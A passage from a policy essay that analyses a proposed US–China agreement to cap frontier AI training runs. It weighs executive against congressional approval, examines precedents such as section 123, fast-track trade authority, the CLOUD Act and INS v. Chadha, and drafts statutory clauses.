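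The exit clause has to allow for a real emergency without making it easy to leave:

> A Party may withdraw on twelve months' written notice, giving its reasons. Four months' notice is enough if a state outside the Agreement is assembling 100,000 or more advanced chips and refuses to observe the cap. All duties, including inspections, shall continue until withdrawal takes effect. After the Agreement ends, each Party shall continue to protect confidential information obtained through inspections.

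Twelve months' notice guards against a sudden exit like the American one from the 2015 Iran deal. The shorter period covers the danger Finke describes, and the chip count makes it harder for a government to invent such a danger. Continued inspections would make it harder to start a forbidden training run during the notice period. The last sentence protects companies whose records foreign inspectors have already seen.

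Congress would add its own rules to the American statute:

> The President shall not withdraw from the Agreement unless an Act of Congress authorises it. Either House may sue to enforce this section. If the President withdraws without authority, the ban on training runs above the cap shall remain in force. If China withdraws or the Agreement expires, the ban shall end on the same day. Inspections and disclosures to China shall end when the Agreement does.

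The statute includes a right to sue, which Congress left out of the NATO statute, although a court could still refuse to hear the case. Even if a court held the first sentence unconstitutional, the ban would still discourage a President from leaving. The fourth sentence keeps American companies from being bound alone after China leaves. Congress would also have to decide what happens to the ban if the United States ends the agreement because of a Chinese breach. A President who could declare a breach alone could lift the cap whenever he liked, so the statute should require Congress to confirm his finding within a fixed time.

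## Who should decide: the executive, the legislature or both

A President could take the example agreement to Congress or, at considerable legal risk, try to conclude it alone. Which option is lawful and which is wiser are separate questions. Most people who have argued about which is wiser had trade, alliances or nuclear weapons in mind, so we need to check whether their reasons also apply to a limit on AI training.

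### Speed, secrecy and one negotiator

John Jay made the case for the executive in *Federalist* No. 64 (1788), writing that treaty negotiations sometimes need "perfect secrecy" and "immediate despatch", which large assemblies are bad at. AI seems to strengthen his point about speed. A site with 100,000 chips can finish a run at the example agreement's cap in about a month, and few legislatures pass a controversial law that quickly. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will struggle because lawmakers work in small steps while the technology changes fast.

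Speed matters more in running an agreement than in approving it. Inspectors may have to act within 48 hours, and the cap may have to change every year, whereas a government approves the text once. Congress can authorise officials in advance to make the quick decisions.

Congress can also move fast. It approved SALT I less than four months after Nixon signed it, and in 2001 it took three days to authorise force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks. But legislators in a hurry tend to hand over broad powers. Presidents of both parties relied on the 2001 authorisation's one operative sentence for twenty years to use force against groups and in countries it did not name.

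Presidents can also undo decisions quickly, which is a problem for a five-year limit because it needs steadiness at least as much as speed. Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed licence requirements on Anthropic's models with one letter and lifted them 18 days later, and presidents left the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement without a vote in Congress.

Secrecy is a better argument for leaving the decision to the executive. The example agreement requires sites with 10,000 chips or more to be declared, roughly the size that intelligence services could probably find without help. If a senator asked in an open hearing why the threshold was not 1,000, an honest official would have to explain what American intelligence can miss. But legislators can hear this in private. The Senate held a closed session on the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 before it voted, and both houses have intelligence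 committees. Negotiators can also keep their talks secret and still publish the text they want approved.

The President is also the only person who can speak for the United States abroad, as Hathaway accepts in *Presidential Power over International Law*. China would still face one negotiator if Congress voted at the end of the talks. The danger is that China makes its concessions and then faces new demands from Congress. Trade laws forbid amendments to a finished agreement for this reason.

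### Consent, money and public reasons

A training cap would stop companies from doing something that is now lawful and would let foreign inspectors into their buildings. People in a democracy normally expect their representatives to vote on such rules. If the President can impose them by agreeing with China, he can make domestic law without Congress.

Defenders of presidential power answer that voters can punish a president who makes a bad agreement. Hathaway replies that elections are a poor check on any single agreement, because voters often don't know it exists, and those who dislike it may care more about the economy. A second-term president does not face the voters again, and this would apply to Trump if he signed the example agreement in 2027.

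Another defence is that Congress can refuse to fund an agreement it dislikes. Suppose the President signs the example agreement alone and then asks Congress to fund an inspection agency. Congress can pay for a policy it never approved, or refuse and put the United States in breach. Hathaway considers both choices unacceptable.

Funding chip inspectors would not by itself give anyone the power to enforce a cap on AI training. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam that threatened a rare fish, even though Congress had kept funding the dam after passing the Endangered Species Act. The Court declined to treat the appropriations as a change in the law, and the same reasoning would apply to a budget line for inspectors.

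Legislative approval also makes an administration explain in public why the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and what Chinese engineers may see, and people who know the industry could respond. An engineer at a hearing might point out something that negotiators working in secret had missed, for example, that two linked sites of 9,000 chips each would escape declaration.

The weakness of this case is that a legislature can refuse for reasons most of the public does not share. In theory, senators from the 17 least populous states can block a treaty in the US Senate, because their 34 votes are enough to defeat one if all 100 senators vote. Those states had 24.6 million people at the 2020 census, or 7.4 per cent of the population of the fifty states.

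Such a bloc is unlikely to form, because Hawaii and Delaware usually elect Democrats while Wyoming and Idaho usually elect Republicans. The filibuster looks little better by this measure, since the 41 senators needed to sustain one could come from the 21 smallest states, which have 11.2 per cent of the population. But a statute also needs a majority in the House, where seats roughly follow population.

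In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway traces the two-thirds rule to regional fears of the 1780s, including those of the slaveholding states, and sees no reason to preserve it. The rule would protect the wrong people here, because several of the developers that a cap would restrain have their headquarters in California, which has two Senate votes, the same as Wyoming.

### Whether a harder vote makes a promise more credible

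A negotiator may get better terms if approval at home is difficult. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a President who is free to accept anything may concede too much, because the other side expects him to give way. A President who needs Congress's approval can truthfully say that some terms would never pass. Robert Putnam later described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which a negotiator has to satisfy both a foreign government and his own country. The fewer deals his country would accept, the more the foreign government must concede to reach one.

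Jimmy Carter used the need for Senate approval as leverage in the talks over the Panama Canal, when he warned Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger it. The Senate approved both canal treaties in 1978, each by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary. It also added a condition on the use of American troops that nearly led Panama to reject the deal.

Hathaway cites models by the political scientist Helen Milner in which a greater distance between President and Congress does not always improve the terms of an agreement if one side knows less than the other. Other states will also not want to negotiate with a President who can rarely deliver what he promises.

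Another advantage of involving the legislature is credibility. China's main fear about an American promise is probably that the next President will drop it. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that governments make more credible promises when their legislatures take part through established procedures. Foreign governments learn early what the legislature will accept, and legislators who helped to shape a promise are more willing to carry it out. Some of her evidence comes from Europe. Denmark, whose parliament instructs ministers before they vote in Brussels, had one of the best records of putting EU directives into national law. This is only a correlation, and Denmark may have done well simply because it is well run.

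John Yoo took the argument further in *Rational Treaties* (2011), which applies bargaining theory to the choice between treaties and statutes. Rivals often fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both, because neither knows how much the other wants it or whether the other will keep it. A President who seeks the consent of two-thirds of the Senate gives the other side information on both points, because he would not spend so much effort on a promise he meant to break. Yoo therefore sees value in the treaty procedure, which Hathaway would mostly abandon.

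Hathaway also thinks that wide support makes a promise last, but she would seek that support from both houses of Congress. An agreement that Congress has not approved may fail if Congress later refuses to pass the laws or provide the money needed to carry it out. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and China would lose as much from it as from a deliberate breach.

Yoo's argument is somewhat weaker for the example agreement, because the agreement's supporters need a statute with penalties for American companies in any case, and the ban in that statute would survive a President's withdrawal from the agreement. That ban is probably better evidence to China of American intentions than seven extra Senate votes would be. Seeking those votes is also risky, because another Senate rejection like that of the nuclear test ban could give China a reason not to ratify.

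Even supporters of statutes have taken one reason to prefer a treaty seriously. The constitutional lawyer Louis Henkin thought the two forms generally interchangeable but, as Hathaway notes, he warned that a major disarmament agreement might seem to need the "dignity" of a treaty. American diplomats could ask their Chinese counterparts whether that dignity matters to them.

### When one office controls the limit

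Whoever enforces a training cap decides, in effect, which organisations may build the most capable AI. An official with that power could help a friendly company by ignoring its violations, or delay a rival with inspections.

This became a practical concern in 2026. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how the administration handled new models as a secret licensing system, and points out that it exempted Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download. American companies therefore faced restrictions that some Chinese competitors did not, under rules the public could not read. The think tank opposes the administration on many other issues, but the June letters to Anthropic support its account of how much discretion officials had.

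In the worst case, a President enforces the cap on every company while a federal laboratory secretly exceeds it. That would matter because, as O'Keefe (2026) explains in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an AI system built to obey would not refuse unlawful orders. Many soldiers and civil servants would, because they have consciences and fear prosecution. One AI system might also eventually do the work of an entire department.

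O'Keefe wants Congress to forbid certain government uses of AI, such as criminal investigations and domestic military deployments, until Congress has approved a particular system by statute. Although his subject is government use rather than limits on training, Congress could apply the same method to training. It could ban every run above the cap, including federal runs, and give the President no power to grant exceptions.

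He admits that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge. He proposes a research office that belongs to Congress, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that members need not rely on the executive's experts. That office could also check whether a proposed training cap would work.

Congress is a weaker check when the President's party controls it. Hathaway adds that Congress has usually given presidents power over agreements in such periods, when it trusted them, and that later Congresses could not get it back. The Democrats who take over both houses in January 2027 will have strong reason to watch a Republican President, but a statute they pass may still be in force when one party controls both branches. Fixed numbers and published rules would then protect companies better than hearings would.

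### What politicians and critics say

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump's Washington summit with Xi, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to the President. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted a formal agreement with China on how developers build, test and use frontier AI models, with "technological verification" of its terms. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and compared the task to nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. They wanted Congress to pass domestic safeguards without waiting for the talks.

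The letter is evidence that some senators want a verifiable agreement, but in the passages the committee released, they did not ask for a vote on it. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders used the word "treaty" when he urged Trump to make a deal with Xi. In ordinary speech, "treaty" need not mean an agreement that goes to the Senate.

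Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a bill that goes much further than the main proposals in Congress. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the example agreement's cap. The bill would direct the United States to pursue international agreements (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Congress would limit American companies first and leave the diplomacy to the President, who could pursue it slowly or not at all. The bill had little chance in the old Congress and will have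 to be reintroduced in the new one.

The administration opposes a pause. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Two weeks later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Trump sounded more flexible after the Shenzhen meeting in November. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A cap on the largest training runs might well be such a rule.

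Other critics would reject the example agreement whoever approved it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make American companies obey while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese ones did not. They think nobody can inspect or cap computing time, because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. They would have the United States deny China chips and other technology instead. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the essay that makes the claim about inspection.)

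Their plan has a problem similar to the one they find in arms control. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where chips go, and they list smuggling and cloud rental as ways around the current controls. An agreement would at least let inspectors into Chinese sites. Their point about unequal enforcement is harder to answer, and it matters to the choice of branch because a statute would bind American companies more firmly than a President's promise. The clause that ends the American ban if China withdraws would reduce the inequality, especially if Congress extended it to cover blocked inspections.

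McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, also doubt that companies or governments would give inspectors enough access, and they would have the United States engage only in dialogue. Neither pair of critics addresses which branch should approve a training limit, and neither do the officials and politicians above. O'Keefe's is the closest current proposal, but it covers a different subject.

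### Three ways Congress already shares the decision

Congress has written several laws under which the President negotiates but does not decide everything. Three of them suit different parts of a training agreement.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs agreements to supply other countries with nuclear materials and equipment for civilian use. It lists nine terms these agreements must normally contain. For example, the other country must promise not to use what it receives for weapons, protect it from theft, and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing the material or passing it on. Safeguards on the material must continue even if the agreement ends.

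The State Department, with the Energy Department's help, negotiates each nuclear cooperation agreement. The President then sends it to Congress with an assessment of the risk that it will spread nuclear weapons. Congressional committees have 30 days for consultation, followed by 60 days in which Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Both periods count only days of "continuous session", which exclude long recesses. If Congress does nothing, the agreement can take effect. But if the President wants to omit a required term, Congress must pass a resolution of approval, as it did for India in 2008.

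Congress approved the first section 123 agreement between the United States and China in December 1985, but barred nuclear exports under it until the President certified, among other things, that arrangements for checking their peaceful use would be effective. No President did so until 1998. The two countries signed a successor in April 2015, and it took effect that October. The first agreement shows that Congress can demand a great deal when it votes on a text, and that a condition can delay an agreement for twelve years after both countries have approved it.

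Trade promotion authority, the current name for fast track, leaves the final decision with Congress. The 2015 version set objectives for the negotiators and required the President to notify Congress 90 days, and publish the text 60 days, before signing an agreement. He then submitted a bill to approve the agreement and change American law. Both houses had to vote within 90 session days, and nobody could amend the bill or filibuster it.

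Legislators still had influence because they could threaten to vote no. House Democrats held up the replacement for NAFTA in 2019 until the three governments strengthened its labour rules. The authority to start new agreements under the 2015 law expired in July 2021.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 addresses a problem close to promise (c). American law generally barred technology companies from giving foreign police the content of customers' messages. The act lifts that ban for countries with a qualifying agreement, so Congress changed domestic law before any agreement existed. The Attorney General must certify that the other country's laws and the agreement meet the act's standards. Congress then has 180 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The Attorney General must renew the certification every five years, or the agreement lapses. Britain signed the first such agreement in October 2019,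 and it took effect three years later.

| | Section 123 | Trade promotion authority (2015) | CLOUD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Congress sets in advance | Nine required terms | Negotiating objectives and a timetable | Standards for the other country and the agreement |
| Time for Congress | 90 days of continuous session | Up to 90 session days after the bill arrives | 180 days |
| If Congress does nothing | The agreement can take effect | The agreement fails | The agreement can take effect |
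| Changes to domestic law | Not in the agreement; exports still need licences | In the bill that approves the agreement | Already in the act |

### What *Chadha* did to the power to say no

A waiting period used to give Congress more control than it does now. Before 1983, many statutes included a legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the President's signature.

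Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him remain because deporting him would cause extreme hardship, but the House voted in 1975 to cancel that decision, as the statute allowed. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held that the House could not do this alone, because the measure had to pass both houses and go to the President, who may veto it.

Hathaway shows how much influence over foreign affairs Congress lost when *Chadha* struck down the legislative veto. Congress had never vetoed an arms sale, but presidents had reduced the quantities or attached conditions to avoid a veto. After the ruling, Congress could have granted the President narrower powers, but in most cases it kept the broad grants and either removed the legislative veto or replaced it with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Hathaway points out that such a resolution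 adds almost nothing, because Congress can always override an agreement in domestic law by passing a later statute. A guaranteed vote and a delay still have some value, but the President can keep an agreement that majorities in both houses oppose, as the Iran review act allowed.

Under the emergency laws, for example, both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

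Congress can stop the President from using his veto to protect an agreement it opposes by requiring a resolution of approval before the agreement takes effect. The agreement then fails if Congress does nothing, and a President who wants it will sign the resolution. An expiry date works the same way, because the President needs a new statute to continue the agreement.

### An authorising statute for the example agreement

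An American statute could combine the required terms of section 123, the guaranteed vote of trade promotion authority and the CLOUD Act's advance change in domestic law. Its main clauses might read:

> The President may negotiate an agreement with China that caps training runs at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP for no more than five years. The agreement must cover military runs, give both countries equal rights of inspection, and protect trade secrets. The President must send Congress the text and a classified assessment of whether the United States could detect a forbidden run. Each House must vote on a joint resolution of approval within 60 days, without amendment, and the agreement may not enter into force unless Congress enacts that resolution. The ban on runs above the cap and the rules on declarations and inspections take effect with the agreement. If a run poses an immediate danger to the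 public, the President may order it to stop for up to 60 days, but may not renew the order without an Act of Congress.

The main political fight, over the penalties and the rules for inspectors, would come before the talks. China would then know what American law would require of American companies, and Congress could later vote on the text alone. Because that second vote would follow the negotiation, the result would also meet Hathaway's condition for replacing a treaty with a statute.

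The emergency clause meets the strongest part of the argument from speed. Sixty days is twice the time a 100,000-chip site needs to reach the cap, so an order could stop a dangerous run while Congress considered what to do. The order would expire automatically, and the President could not extend it with a veto. Courts might still have to decide what counts as an immediate danger.

The statute has other weak points. A filibuster could block it, as with any fast-track law, and the President would have to sign it or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Even if it passed, it could not make a reluctant President negotiate. Trump's statements suggest that he would want, at a minimum, a higher cap.

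A promise of a quick vote is not a guarantee, because each house can change its own rules without the President's agreement, and *Chadha* does not prevent that. In April 2008 George W. Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of House leaders. The House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011. American negotiators should tell China that a quick vote is very likely but not certain.

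Congress would have the least control after approving the agreement. If the technical body lowered the cap within the permitted range and an agency issued the matching rule, Congress could stop the rule only by passing a statute, which the President might veto. The President could also overlook Chinese violations, since the courts seldom question such judgements. A narrow range and the five-year term would limit the damage, and the research office that O'Keefe proposes could report violations that the executive preferred not to mention. Congress could then refuse to extend the agreement, and the President could not use a veto to keep it in force.
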